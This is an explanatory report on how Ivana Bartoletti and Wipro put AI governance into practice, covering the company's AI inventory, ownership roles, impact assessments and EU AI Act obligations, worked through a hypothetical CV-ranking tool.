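# Ivana Bartoletti on putting AI governance into practice inside companies

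## Bartoletti's role and the case for governing AI inside companies

AI governance is the set of rules, roles and checks an organisation uses to decide which AI to use, how to use it, and who is responsible for the results. Ivana Bartoletti leads this work as Vice President and Global Chief Privacy and AI Governance Officer at Wipro, a technology services and consulting company based in Bengaluru, India, with more than 230,000 employees. Much of what she tells business audiences in talks and interviews supports the claim that a company that governs its AI well will get more out of it.

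Bartoletti trained in law and political science and learned to code later. She told AI Magazine (2026) that she was drawn to technology by an interest in who holds power, how they exercise it and whose interests it serves. Power also appears in the subtitle of her book, *An Artificial Revolution: On Power, Politics and AI*. In *AI literacy is ‘crucial’ for individuals and more regulation is needed*, a December 2024 interview for UN News, she told Samaan that a database is not neutral because someone chose what went into it, so the predictions that AI makes about people are not neutral either.

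In 2018 she co-founded Women Leading in AI, a network that promotes women's leadership in the field and tries to influence AI policy. As a technical director at Deloitte, she worked on privacy programmes for clients' AI and blockchain projects, according to the firm's staff profile, *Ivana Bartoletti*. She advises the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and co-wrote a study for it on how AI affects gender equality. From January 2021 to January 2023 she was a visiting policy fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, where she studied how countries can share data while protecting privacy and human rights.

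Bartoletti joined Wipro in 2021, and her title in January 2023 was global data privacy officer, according to Virginia Tech's *Pamplin College of Business names Ivana Bartoletti as inaugural visiting cybersecurity* (2023). A conference programme, DeepFest's *Ivana Bartoletti* (2024), listed her in March 2024 as Global Chief Privacy Officer, without mentioning AI. The document history in Wipro's *Responsible Use and Development of AI* shows that the holder of the combined privacy and AI office approved a revision of the company's AI policy on 30 September 2024. Wipro therefore probably added AI to the title between March and September 2024, after adopting the first version of the policy in June 2023.

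Her job, as she described it to AI Magazine, has three parts. She works with Wipro's engineering, legal, product and client teams to turn principles about privacy and AI into action. She also represents the company in international forums, contributes to regulatory consultations, and talks to policymakers and standards bodies about how the frameworks they are writing will work in practice. The third part is to watch for risks that regulation does not yet cover. Her examples include AI agents, which carry out a sequence of actions with little human direction, and emotional AI, which tries to read or respond to people's feelings. In May 2026 she expected the open questions about how to govern such systems to be answered within 18 months.

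Regulators need to hear from people who will have to apply their rules, but a company that explains what is workable also has an interest in what the rules require. Bartoletti thinks governance work inside companies and policy work improve each other, since nobody can make serious policy without knowing how organisations function.

She gives a similar reason for taking a corporate job. She told the magazine that writing, advising governments and speaking at conferences all matter, but that to change how AI gets built, "you have to work inside the organisations that are building and deploying it".

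### Terms and law

Bartoletti came to AI from privacy, the field that also produced several AI governance tools. *Privacy by design* means building the protection of personal data into a system from the earliest plans. Before collecting customers' dates of birth, for example, a team asks whether it needs them. A *data protection impact assessment*, or DPIA, is a documented study of the risks that a use of personal data poses to people. An *AI impact assessment* is broader and covers any effect an AI system may have on people, including harms that involve no personal data. For example, a factory worker could be injured by following a chatbot's wrong instructions for a machine, even if the chatbot used no data about the worker.

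Two European laws form much of the background. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal ground for using personal data, to tell people what they do with it, and to complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when the risk to people is likely to be high. The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets its heaviest duties for uses it classes as high-risk, with different duties for the organisation that develops a system and the one that uses it. Both laws can apply to companies outside Europe, including Wipro.

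### From legal minimum to competitive advantage

Bartoletti starts her argument from existing law, telling Dixit (2025) in *AI and trust*, an interview for Business Today, that "AI is already regulated." Her example is financial services, which already has extensive rules, and she sees no reason why they should stop applying when a bank uses AI. A lender that turns down applicants by algorithm must still obey the law on lending and discrimination. Companies therefore have no excuse to wait for AI-specific legislation before they govern their use of AI.

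Yet she argues elsewhere that existing law copes badly with AI agents. At a session in Delhi in February 2026, available in full on Dailymotion, she proposed that governments first look at the harms that appear, then check whether existing legislation covers them, and only then add guidance or new law.

Bartoletti also argues that obeying the law is a minimum. A company can meet every legal requirement and still leave people with no idea of what it does to them. In a separate interview, AI Magazine's *Wipro’s Ivana Bartoletti on AI Governance and Privacy*, she said that people should learn why a company refused them a loan or targeted them with an advertisement. She also doubted that anyone reads all the terms and conditions. She went further with Samaan, saying that it is unfair to make individuals responsible for their own safety online when companies know and control so much more than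 they do. On this view, companies have to do more to protect people than publish their terms.

The higher standard is what she calls *trust by design*. AI Magazine reports that this means building AI that a fully informed person would consider trustworthy. People often trust things they do not understand, so popularity with users would not satisfy her test. A company can easily win uninformed trust, for instance by giving a chatbot a human name and a warm voice. AI Magazine reports that Bartoletti counts this among the most overlooked risks in AI because it leads users to attribute human qualities to a machine.

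But the fully informed person is hypothetical, so someone in the company has to guess what that person would think, and whoever does so may want to release a product. The standard is easier to check when Bartoletti applies it to a particular kind of system. For agents, she asks that outsiders be able to follow and audit what the system did, that humans have meaningful oversight, and that the organisation be able to recover from the agent's mistakes.

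Bartoletti's final argument is commercial. She told Aryan (2026), in the March 2026 Business Standard report *Technolegal approach of India on AI pragmatic*, that companies should treat governance as a "strategic capability" if they want innovation to last, and that risk management is only one part of it. At the Delhi session she first said that AI governance had nothing to do with compliance, law or risk management, then corrected herself to say that it was not only about them. She explained that a lot of AI brings poorer returns than companies expect because they choose the wrong models, use cases or appetite for risk. She had led a "massive rethinking" of AI governance inside Wipro along these lines.

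There are two commercial claims here, and they need different evidence. One is that customers prefer AI they can trust, so a company that earns trust will outsell one that is merely compliant. The other is that governance helps a company pick better projects, which would be true by definition if "governance" includes choosing the right model for the right purpose. The narrower claim worth testing is that the reviews, assessments and sign-offs a governance team adds lead to more AI in use, or to better returns from it.

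### Wipro's Responsible AI Charter

Wipro has its own statement of what lies beyond compliance. The Responsible AI Charter, which Wipro publishes as a company document and not as Bartoletti's personal view, has four dimensions:

- **Individual.** AI should protect human dignity. Wipro commits itself to privacy and security by design, to testing for fairness, and to protecting copyrighted and proprietary information.
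- **Social.** AI should benefit society. The commitments here include AI impact assessments centred on individuals and communities, action against misinformation and the misuse of synthetic content, and attention to the effects on jobs.
- **Technical.** Systems should be robust, safe and secure, with controls across their whole life and compliance with laws around the world.
- **Environmental.** Wipro undertakes to use computing and data sparingly, through cloud services, data minimisation and more synthetic data.

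Much of the individual and technical dimensions restates what privacy, discrimination and security law already requires of companies in many countries, while the social and environmental dimensions go further. Collecting less data is an old privacy rule, but Wipro also lists it as an environmental measure because storing and processing data uses energy. Bartoletti makes the same connection when she tells organisations to ask first whether they need all the data they hold. Synthetic data, which a model generates to reproduce the patterns of real records without describing real people, appeals to her on both privacy and environmental grounds, though she warns that poor quality and the risk of re-identifying someone remain problems.

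The Charter sets no targets or dates for any of this, so an outsider cannot use it to judge how well Wipro is doing. The company's AI policy is more specific in places. Under the policy, for example, staff should prefer the one with demonstrably lower energy use or carbon footprint when two AI tools are equally capable.

### Does governance pay?

Beside its interview with Bartoletti, AI Magazine printed a figure from Wipro that four in five AI initiatives never grow from a trial into wide use. The figure probably comes from Wipro's *State of Data4AI Report 2025* (2025), which drew on more than 150 industry leaders. In that report, Wipro attributes the failures to a "data maturity gap", meaning that the companies' data was not fit for the purpose. This is a different cause from the one Bartoletti gives, though a reader could easily take the figure as evidence for her argument.

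The two explanations overlap a little. *Closing the intelligence gap* (2025), a World Economic Forum article with Wipro authors, argues that AI scales when data is high-quality, accessible and "well-governed". But data governance in this sense covers whether records are accurate and who may use them. A company could have accurate records and still have no process for deciding whether AI should screen job applicants. By November 2026, Wipro (2026) was blaming stalled projects in South Africa on fragmented data, teams working separately and a lack of repeatable proof that AI delivers results.

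Other companies that, like Wipro, sell help in making AI projects succeed report different figures, partly because they count different things. IBM's *Why AI projects fail* cites the company's 2025 survey of chief executives, in which 16% of AI initiatives had spread across the whole company. That is close to Wipro's number, although a project that has not yet spread that far has not necessarily failed. HCLTech, a rival of Wipro's, surveyed 467 senior executives at large companies and found that nearly 43% of major AI initiatives were likely to fail, according to Business Today's *AI is booming, so why does HCLTech see 43% of enterprise projects* (2026).

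A survey by Bartoletti's own employer, Wipro, and the analyst firm HFS Research provides the most awkward evidence for her case. It covered more than 100 top executives at companies with over $1 billion in revenue. In Wipro's summary, *AI is ready but your operating model and change muscle are not*, 37% of executives cited workers' fear of replacement as an obstacle to AI, and 31% cited workflows not designed for humans and AI to share. Only 8% cited a lack of trust in AI's recommendations. If distrust were the main obstacle, that share should be much higher.

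The survey weakens her claim about trust but does not refute it, because the executives were answering for their own organisations and customers may well be warier. It also modestly supports the other half of her argument, about choosing and organising AI well. 65% said that urgency rather than strategy was driving their spending, and most companies had not redesigned their decision rights or their routes for escalating a problem, both of which are part of governance.

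None of these surveys shows whether governance causes better results. To find out, a researcher would need to compare similar projects with and without a governance review, and track how many reached regular use and what they earned. A clear correlation between strong governance and high returns would not be enough, since a well-run company is likely to have both.

Wipro sells AI governance services, which is a further reason for caution when Bartoletti tells executives that governance is a competitive advantage. Her remit covers client work as well as internal practice, and she told AI Magazine that Wipro helps clients to govern AI and to get value from it "rather than staying in pilot purgatory". The company has also offered a service called *Trustworthy AI* on the Digital Marketplace, the British government's purchasing site, that looks for historic bias in data and tests how robust a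 model is.

A more modest commercial case for governance is that, like insurance, it can be worth buying even if it never raises revenue. Wipro's annual report for the 2026 financial year lists flawed algorithms, bias and uncertain regulation as risks that could cause the company legal, financial and reputational damage, according to Free Press Journal's *Wipro Flags Rising AI Risks, Warns Of Legal & Financial Impact*. Companies list risks generously in such reports, so this is weak evidence of how likely the damage is. Bartoletti's argument from power doesn't depend on a commercial case, because a person whom an algorithm refuses a loan deserves a reason whether or not giving one is profitable.

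Her choice of job implies the best reply to the charge of self-interest, which is that a practitioner sees how companies make decisions about AI, while an outside critic mostly sees the results. In Delhi she described working with product managers on the design of agents and telling them to have the agent stop and ask a human before it touches very personal information. Her account is useful because it shows how a safeguard gets into a product, which surveys of executives do not capture. It cannot show how often the product managers take the advice, or whether their products are better for it. Answering that would require Wipro's internal records of how many projects its reviewers changed or stopped, and how the changed projects later performed.

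## Setting up the programme and deciding who owns it

Bartoletti's first step is to find out what AI the company already runs. She told AI Magazine that most organisations lack a clear picture of which AI systems they have, who owns them, what decisions those systems influence and what data they use. She wants companies to answer those questions with an audit before they choose controls.

The audit produces an AI inventory, which works best as a register with one entry for each use of AI. A list of software alone wouldn't show how the risks differ between uses. The same chatbot may draft marketing emails in one department and rank job applicants in another, and only the ranking can affect who gets hired.

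The entry below is invented, and most of it answers Bartoletti's questions. The rows on risk and approval follow *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, a November 2026 opinion piece in which Houlihan, an executive at Ireland's investment agency, says companies should connect each use of AI to a responsible owner, a risk assessment and evidence for its approval.

| Field | Sample entry |
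|---|---|
| System | CV-ranking feature in recruitment software from an outside supplier |
| Use | Ranks applicants for graduate engineering jobs |
| Owner | Head of graduate recruitment |
| Decision it influences | Which applicants a recruiter interviews |
| Data | CVs, application forms, past hiring decisions |
| Risk | High, because it affects who gets a job |
| Approval | Name of approver, date, conditions (a recruiter reads every CV the tool ranks low), date of next check |

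The owner is often the hardest field to fill in. The IT department installed the software, the supplier maintains it and the recruiters use it, so each can reasonably think the tool belongs to someone else. A sensible test is whether the person named could switch the tool off.

Bartoletti's order matters because most controls depend on someone asking for permission. A company that reviews every request to buy an AI tool will still miss the ranking feature if the supplier of its recruitment software adds it in a routine update, because nobody needs to request a purchase. Ashley Casovan, who runs the AI Governance Center at IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, gave a similar example in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, in which a company suddenly has an AI chatbot that can act as an agent after a system update. Employees also use free tools on their own accounts.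 To find these tools and features, a company has to search purchase records, network traffic and suppliers' release notes, as well as ask people what they use.

Wipro keeps a register of approved tools, and staff may use only those tools for work. The AI policy does not describe an inventory of the tools staff actually use and what they use them for, although the risk questionnaires that staff complete could supply many of the entries.

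### Wipro's policy from 2023 to 2026

Controls chosen early can also target the wrong kind of AI. Wipro's first AI policy, *Responsible Use and Development of Generative AI*, covered only systems that generate content such as text, images and code. The General Counsel and the Chief Risk Officer approved it on 12 June 2023, a little over six months after the release of ChatGPT. Staff had to submit every use of generative AI to a taskforce, and a steering committee had to approve it before anyone put it into practice. The policy would not have covered a statistical model that scored employees' performance, though Wipro's existing privacy and security rules would have.

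Wipro says the September 2024 revision, which Bartoletti's office approved, changed the contact details and escalation routes. The same office approved a much larger revision, covering all AI, on 7 April 2026. The document history lists no change of scope in 2024, so Wipro's main AI policy probably applied only to generative AI for almost three years.

The steering committee does not appear in the 2026 text. Staff must now complete a risk classification questionnaire before they develop or deploy any AI system, and the AI governance team recommends controls for high-risk systems. Client work gets closer attention, since the Responsible AI Taskforce still reviews every client use.

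Reviewing every request made sense in 2023, when few people had experience with generative AI and a committee could learn a lot from doing so. But it takes more time as requests multiply. A committee that spends half an hour on each of 400 uses needs 200 hours, or five working weeks, and much of that time would go on harmless uses like meeting summaries. Long queues also give staff a reason not to declare a tool, which makes the inventory less accurate.

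Sorting by risk leaves more time for the CV-ranking tool. But it works only if the form is accurate, and at Wipro the people who want to use the AI fill it in. A project manager in a hurry could describe the CV tool, perhaps sincerely, as software that organises documents.

At Mastercard, a core governance team screens AI projects and brings in specialists for particular risks, according to IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. Potentially high-risk projects go to a council of senior leaders, which the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer chair together.

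For a company as large as Wipro, sorting is the better method, as long as someone independent rechecks a random sample of the forms marked low-risk. Wipro's policy doesn't require this check, but the enterprise risk management team, which plans the company's audits of AI use, could add it.

### Who does what

Suppose Wipro's own recruiters wanted the CV-ranking tool. Recruitment is on the policy's list of restricted uses, so they would need documented sign-off from an authorised person. The work would divide roughly like this:

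| Group | Its part in the CV-ranking case |
|---|---|
| Responsible AI Taskforce | Analyses whether the use is appropriate, what could go wrong and what would reduce the risk. Its members come from several departments and keep their ordinary jobs. |
| AI Governance function | Sets the standards, gives or takes part in the formal sign-off, reports on AI risk to senior leaders and the board, and answers to regulators and auditors. This is a permanent team. |
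| Data Privacy | Sets the method for assessing uses of personal data and checks new suppliers. |
| Security and IT | The Chief Information Security Officer defines the security controls. The Chief Information Officer installs them and monitors for risks to data. |
| Legal | Drafts the contract terms on AI and advises on liability. |
| Human resources | Ensures that a person signs off on employment decisions, and oversees training in how to use AI. |
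| Enterprise risk management | Plans the audits. |

The 2023 version had no entries for the AI Governance function or human resources. The old taskforce governed the policy and also had to draw on Wipro's investment in generative AI to support new uses. A body that has to promote a technology is badly placed to restrain it, so the separate governance function was an improvement.

The 2026 text does not fully separate the two bodies, though. Wipro makes the Taskforce responsible for "governing AI policy" in its definitions, but gives ownership of the policy framework to the AI Governance function in its table of roles. It also tells staff in one passage to complete the questionnaire for the AI governance team and in another, about client work, to submit it to the Taskforce. Some of this is probably wording left over from 2023.

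The confusion may do no harm if both bodies read the same inbox. Otherwise, a team could send its form to the Taskforce and mistake the advice it receives for approval. The policy is also unclear about whether the AI Governance function signs off on high-risk uses itself or only participates in the sign-off, and Wipro does not specify who else would sign. One address for all questionnaires and one named approver for each high-risk use would solve both problems.

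### Should the privacy office lead?

Wipro has put privacy and AI governance under one executive, which makes practical sense. The GDPR already requires most large companies to keep records of what personal data they use and why, which gives them the beginnings of an AI inventory. Privacy staff also have experience checking suppliers and running data protection impact assessments, to which they can add questions about AI.

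IAPP reports that IBM's Chief Privacy Office built the company's AI governance programme by expanding a system for tracking privacy assessments and GDPR compliance to cover AI as well. The company eventually renamed the team the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology.

Sometimes the privacy office leads AI governance simply because it raised the subject first. At Randstad, a recruitment company, the legal and data protection department noticed the legal implications of more advanced AI in 2018, and IAPP found that the department still ran AI governance.

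The most obvious weakness is technical. A privacy lawyer can ask whether a supplier tested its CV-ranking model, but judging the test usually takes an engineer or a statistician. IBM needed technical specialists to adapt its privacy system for AI. The law firm CMS warns that privacy staff may lack specialist knowledge of AI and already have heavy workloads. Those workloads may be getting heavier. The median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier, according to *State of Privacy 2026*, a survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals by ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals.

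A privacy office may also overlook AI that uses no personal data, such as a coding assistant that introduces a security flaw into a bank's software. Wipro reduces this risk by giving security, legal and quality assurance teams their own duties under the AI policy.

Making one person responsible for both privacy and AI also creates conflicts of interest. CMS gives the example of data minimisation, which can conflict with using a larger dataset to make an AI system more trustworthy. Having one person weigh the two isn't necessarily bad, since someone has to make the trade-off, but others are more likely to notice the disagreement if two people hold the roles.

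The GDPR addresses this conflict for one job, the data protection officer, whom some organisations must appoint to advise on the law and monitor whether they follow it. Article 38(6) lets this officer do other work as long as it creates no conflict of interests. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this rule in February 2023 in *X-FAB Dresden*, a case about a data protection officer who also chaired his employer's works council. It held that a conflict may exist when the other work involves deciding why and how personal data is processed. National courts have to decide whether there is a conflict from the facts of each case.

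A data protection officer could therefore advise on the CV-ranking tool. Deciding that the company will rank applicants by algorithm, and which data the algorithm will use, would probably go beyond the role. Signing off on someone else's proposal falls between the two. An officer who only checks whether the proposal meets legal conditions is still monitoring, but one who redesigns the tool starts to determine how it uses people's data.

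It is unclear whether any of this applies to Bartoletti personally. Her title, chief privacy officer, refers to a management position that a company can define as it likes, not the statutory post of data protection officer. Many companies appoint a separate data protection officer, but Wipro's AI policy does not mention one. If Wipro has a separate officer, Article 38(6) restricts that person's other duties, not Bartoletti's. If she holds both posts, her sign-off on AI uses would need careful limits.

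### Who leads elsewhere

Other companies vary in which department has primary responsibility for AI governance. IAPP's newest breakdown is from its spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people. Privacy led in 22% of organisations, legal and compliance in another 22%, IT in 17%, data governance in 10%, ethics and compliance in 6% and security in 5%. IAPP surveyed its members again between April and June 2025, but the public summary in *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) gives no such breakdown.

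Larger published figures measure other things. CMS cites an older report by IAPP and the accounting firm EY, in which 57% of privacy functions had acquired AI governance responsibilities, but a privacy team can take on some of the work without being in charge. In the same report, 60% of organisations had a dedicated AI governance function or planned one within a year. AdExchanger reported that privacy has primary responsibility at 67% of companies, but it probably misread an IAPP figure about confidence in complying with the EU AI Act.

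IAPP uses that confidence figure to argue that the privacy function is a good place for AI governance. Where privacy led, 67% of respondents were confident that their organisation could comply with the Act, compared with 52% overall and 36% where IT led. Where ethics and compliance led, 74% were confident. But confident respondents can be wrong, and Casovan acknowledges that surveying privacy professionals introduces some bias. Company size may also explain part of the pattern. Organisations where ethics and compliance led had 43,460 employees on average, compared with 24,565 in the whole sample, and large companies can afford more lawyers.

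Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reported different answers from security chiefs surveyed by IANS, a security research firm, and Artico Search, a recruiter. At companies with revenue under $1 billion, the chief information security officer most often had primary accountability (26%). Between $1 billion and $10 billion, it was most often the chief information officer (38%), and above $10 billion, a chief AI officer or head of AI (22%). Wipro belongs in the top group, with revenue of about $10.5 billion in its 2026 financial year, but only 73 of the security chiefs surveyed worked at companies that large, so 22% represents about 16 companies.

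In every size group, 15% to 19% of the security chiefs said that no single executive was accountable. Yet *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026), which covers the same survey, reports that 65% of large organisations had a head of AI security. Companies seem to find it easier to appoint someone to protect AI systems than to decide who is accountable for their use.

These surveys don't show which department runs AI governance best, but they suggest that a company shouldn't copy Wipro's structure just because it looks standard. A company with a strong privacy office and few engineers might start by putting that office in charge, while one that builds its own models may do better with a technical lead and a privacy officer who can object.

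### Measuring the programme

A company also needs a way to tell whether its programme covers the AI it actually uses. In the IAPP survey, 61% of respondents listed a lack of tangible metrics among the difficulties of reporting on AI governance.

Wipro's environmental, social and governance dashboard for the 2026 financial year lists "AI Governance coverage of tools and apps" among the indicators for the company's governance goals, but gives no figure for it. For two other indicators on the same list, the dashboard reports that 92% of staff completed training on the code of conduct and that all targeted suppliers signed the supplier code. The online summary of that year's annual report, *Empowering enterprises to lead in an AI-first world*, has no figure for AI governance coverage either.

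A coverage figure alone would not be enough, because it depends on how hard the company has looked for AI. For example, a company that knows of 400 AI tools and has assessed 340 of them has coverage of 340 ÷ 400, or 85%. If it then searches its purchase records and network traffic and finds another 100 tools that nobody had declared or assessed, coverage falls to 340 ÷ 500, or 68%, even though the company now knows more about its AI and has assessed no fewer tools.

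If managers' bonuses depended on the percentage, they would have a good reason not to look for undeclared tools. The company should therefore publish how many tools it knows about, how many it has assessed and how many undeclared tools it found that year. It should also report high-risk uses separately, because an 85% score is poor if the missing 15% includes the software that ranks job applicants.

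A count of tools also doesn't show how many uses anyone has examined, because an approved chatbot with fifty uses counts once. Wipro would learn more by counting uses, but it would need a proper inventory to do so. It would also have to define "coverage", since a completed questionnaire is much weaker evidence of control than a full review.

### Outside certification

Companies can also have an independent certifier check whether they meet ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles and processes a company uses to manage its AI. Certification applies to this system and does not guarantee that any particular model is accurate or fair.

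Several of Wipro's competitors hold such a certificate. Infosys (2024) announced in May 2024 that TÜV India had certified it. That December, Cognizant (2024) described itself as the first global IT services company with "accredited" certification, which normally means that a separate body has vetted the certifier. HCLTech announced its certificate in July 2026 and said the certified system runs across its delivery model. The certifier DQS has also issued a certificate to a single HCLTech unit, ERS. A client comparing suppliers should therefore check which parts of the business each certificate covers.

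Wipro does not appear to have announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It publishes others, including DNV's *Management System Certificate* for information security under ISO/IEC 27001, so it would have good reason to publicise one for AI. It may hold one without advertising it, or be working towards one, and a client could ask.

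## Assessing an AI use before it goes live

Suppose Wipro's recruiters now ask for the CV-ranking tool. The company's April 2026 policy groups its rules by topic and doesn't number them as steps, but a project team could sensibly take them in this order:

1. Check that the use is not prohibited.
2. Check whether it is restricted and, if so, who has to sign.
3. Complete the risk classification questionnaire.
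4. Carry out a DPIA while the design can still change.
5. Put the supplier through privacy and security checks.
6. If the work is for a client, get the client's approval.
7. Test the tool for bias.
8. Audit it, then sign off.

### Prohibited and restricted uses

Wipro prohibits four kinds of use:

- deepfakes and other synthetic media that misrepresent real people
- automated scoring or profiling by protected characteristics such as race, gender or disability
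- real-time biometric surveillance without an explicit legal basis
- disinformation and misleading content

A CV tool that marked applicants down for being women would clearly break the rule on profiling. A tool with no gender field is a harder case, because it may have learned from past hiring to prefer people without career breaks, which women take more often. Someone reading the rule literally could argue that this tool doesn't score anyone by gender, so the company has to rely on the bias test to detect the bias.

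The restricted list covers recruitment, performance and promotion, eligibility for credit or insurance, legal advice to clients, medical decision support, and content moderation that affects access to services. The policy doesn't make clear whether the authorised person signs off on the tool once, before launch, or on each use of it. It requires sign-off "before any decision is made or output is relied upon", which suggests that someone must approve every recruitment shortlist.

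If 500 people apply and 96 are shortlisted, under the first interpretation someone signs once to approve the tool. Under the second, somebody takes responsibility for the 404 rejections and needs time to read at least some of the CVs. Wipro would do best to require both, because approving the tool doesn't help an applicant it misjudges, and a recruiter who reads CVs one at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern across 500 of them.

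The recruiters then fill in the questionnaire, where they could describe the tool as software that organises documents. That description could affect whether the tool is treated as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Employment* page, which gives examples of how to classify AI under the Act, says a tool that ranks candidates for a shortlist is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because they use the ranking as a main input. A tool that only arranges the information in CVs into a searchable database is normally exempt. Wipro could therefore ask on its form whether the tool ranks people or leaves anyone out, which is harder to get wrong than "Is this high-risk?"

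### DPIAs and AI impact assessments

In a DPIA, the team describes the personal data and what the company will do with it, explains why the company needs it, works out what could go wrong for people and chooses safeguards. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network for data protection officers, also has sections on the legal basis, accuracy, how long to keep the data, and the opinions of the people whose data it is. For the CV tool, the team would have to decide how long to keep rejected applicants' scores and how an applicant could get a mistake corrected.

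Timing matters because a team that has already bought and installed a tool will be reluctant to change it. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, tells companies in *Governance and accountability in AI* to finish the DPIA before they start using the data, get senior managers to sign off on the outcome, and act on the findings.

Wipro requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) during design, but the requirement mentions only generative AI, so it may not cover a CV-ranking tool that uses an ordinary statistical model. The GDPR would probably require a DPIA for such a tool anyway.

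Two other rules would cause the recruiters more trouble. Users must not enter personal data into generative AI tools, so recruiters couldn't enter CVs if the CV tool is built on a large language model. Yet Wipro also requires a DPIA for generative AI uses that involve personal data, so it apparently allows some of them. Developers must also "only use public data" to train a system, which would rule out training the tool on Wipro's past hiring decisions. Wipro probably didn't mean to ban all such uses, and it should say which ones it allows.

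AI impact assessments have no agreed definition. Berrick (2024), in *AI Governance Behind the Scenes*, studied how companies carry them out for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit. The forum read companies' published AI governance documents, held a workshop with more than 20 member companies in July 2024 and interviewed others, consulting more than 60 companies in all. The companies took part anonymously, which probably made them franker, but those that join a privacy forum may well take assessments more seriously than most.

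Berrick found that companies typically take four steps, though not always in the same order. They decide that a use needs an assessment, gather information about the model and the system around it, weigh the risks and benefits, and then choose safeguards and test them. Many repeat the assessment when the system changes or they use it in a new setting. Most consider unintended uses as well as intended ones. For the CV tool, a company might ask what would happen if a manager used it to choose staff for redundancy, or if recruiters stopped reading CVs because the ranking was usually good enough.

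Wipro promises AI impact assessments in its Charter, but its AI policy doesn't describe one. Wipro's questionnaire may cover the same topics, but the policy doesn't include the questions.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The Act has an assessment of its own, the fundamental rights impact assessment. The law firm Freshfields explains that it goes beyond privacy to cover rights such as freedom of expression and access to justice. Under the European Commission's *Article 27* text, the organisation using the system has to describe:

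- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms they could suffer
- how humans will oversee it
- what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

Few private employers will have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment for recruitment. The duty falls on public bodies and on private organisations that provide public services, such as education, healthcare and housing (examples from the European Commission's *Recital 96* text). It also covers organisations that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Wipro could therefore use a high-risk CV tool for its own hiring without an assessment, while a public hospital using the same tool would need one.

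| | DPIA | AI impact assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks to people from a use of personal data | Any effect of an AI system on people | Effects of a high-risk AI system on people's rights |
| Who must do it | Organisations under the GDPR, when the risk is likely to be high | Depends on local law; often voluntary | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers |
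| Who receives it | Usually stays inside the organisation | Usually stays inside the organisation | The organisation sends the results to the authority that enforces the Act |
| Wipro's own CV tool | Probably required for applicants in the EU | Promised in the Charter | Not required |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lets organisations that need both legal assessments copy relevant parts of a DPIA into the fundamental rights assessment or refer to them. The official form is still a draft, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

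The same amendment postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have started on 2 August 2026. The timetable in December 2026 is:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the Act's list, including recruitment and credit scoring |
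| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Older systems get a further exemption. If a supplier starts selling the CV tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model after the deadline without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Public authorities have to make their older high-risk systems meet the requirements by August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline.

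Once the rules apply to a workplace system, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it. People can also demand an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them, according to *Deployer obligations*, a page from the Austrian communications regulator RTR. This is close to Bartoletti's view that a company should tell people why it refused them a loan. For now, an employer that assesses its CV tool does so because of data protection and discrimination law, or its own policy.

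### Deciding what data to use

The DPIA is a good place to ask Bartoletti's first question about data, which is whether the organisation needs it at all. The CV tool can probably rank engineers without their photographs, home addresses or dates of birth, and each could lead it to favour one group over another.

The person testing the tool for bias needs data on gender, but the tool itself does not, so the company can keep that data in a separate file that only the tester can open. Data on disability and ethnicity needs more care because EU law gives it extra protection. Since July 2026, the European Union has let companies that use high-risk AI process such data to find and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The company must restrict access to the data, share it with nobody else, and delete it after correcting the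 bias.

Bartoletti told AI Magazine that synthetic data is particularly valuable in highly regulated or sensitive sectors and helps when real data is scarce or costly to obtain. The team could test the CV tool on invented applications before giving it anyone's real details.

The two risks she warns about, poor quality and re-identification, are worst for small groups. If only three applicants in the real data were blind, the model that generates the synthetic data has few examples to learn from and may produce unrealistic ones. It may also copy one of the three so closely that a colleague could recognise the person. Blurring unusual records protects those people but removes the group the tester wanted to study. And if the model learned from biased hiring decisions, the decisions it generates will probably be biased too. Synthetic data is therefore better for early trials than for the final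 bias test.

### Suppliers and clients

Wipro's suppliers have to pass a risk assessment before staff can use their AI. The assessment covers the supplier's credibility, security and legal compliance, and should also cover bias and energy use. The contract must address privacy, intellectual property and liability.

Many of the companies in Berrick's study had trouble learning how a supplier had built or tested its model. Some suppliers treat the details as commercial secrets. Others don't know them, because they bought the model from another developer or the training data is too large to examine. Sometimes the company is talking to a salesperson who can't answer technical questions.

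Berrick suggests asking fewer questions, finding a technical contact and considering other products. One company said it got further by citing legal obligations in its sector and the risk to the supplier's reputation. The best time to press for test results is before signing the contract, when the supplier still wants the sale. Berrick also reports that companies may examine well-known suppliers less closely. Doing so is a mistake with a CV tool, because a supplier's fame doesn't show how the tool will treat a particular company's applicants.

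If Wipro wanted to use the tool to hire people for a client, it would need permission in the contract or the client's approval. If the contract doesn't mention AI, Wipro's default is not to use it, and the account lead has to raise the matter with the client first. This approval protects the client, but applicants have no say in the contract, so the other checks still matter for them.

### Testing the CV tool for bias

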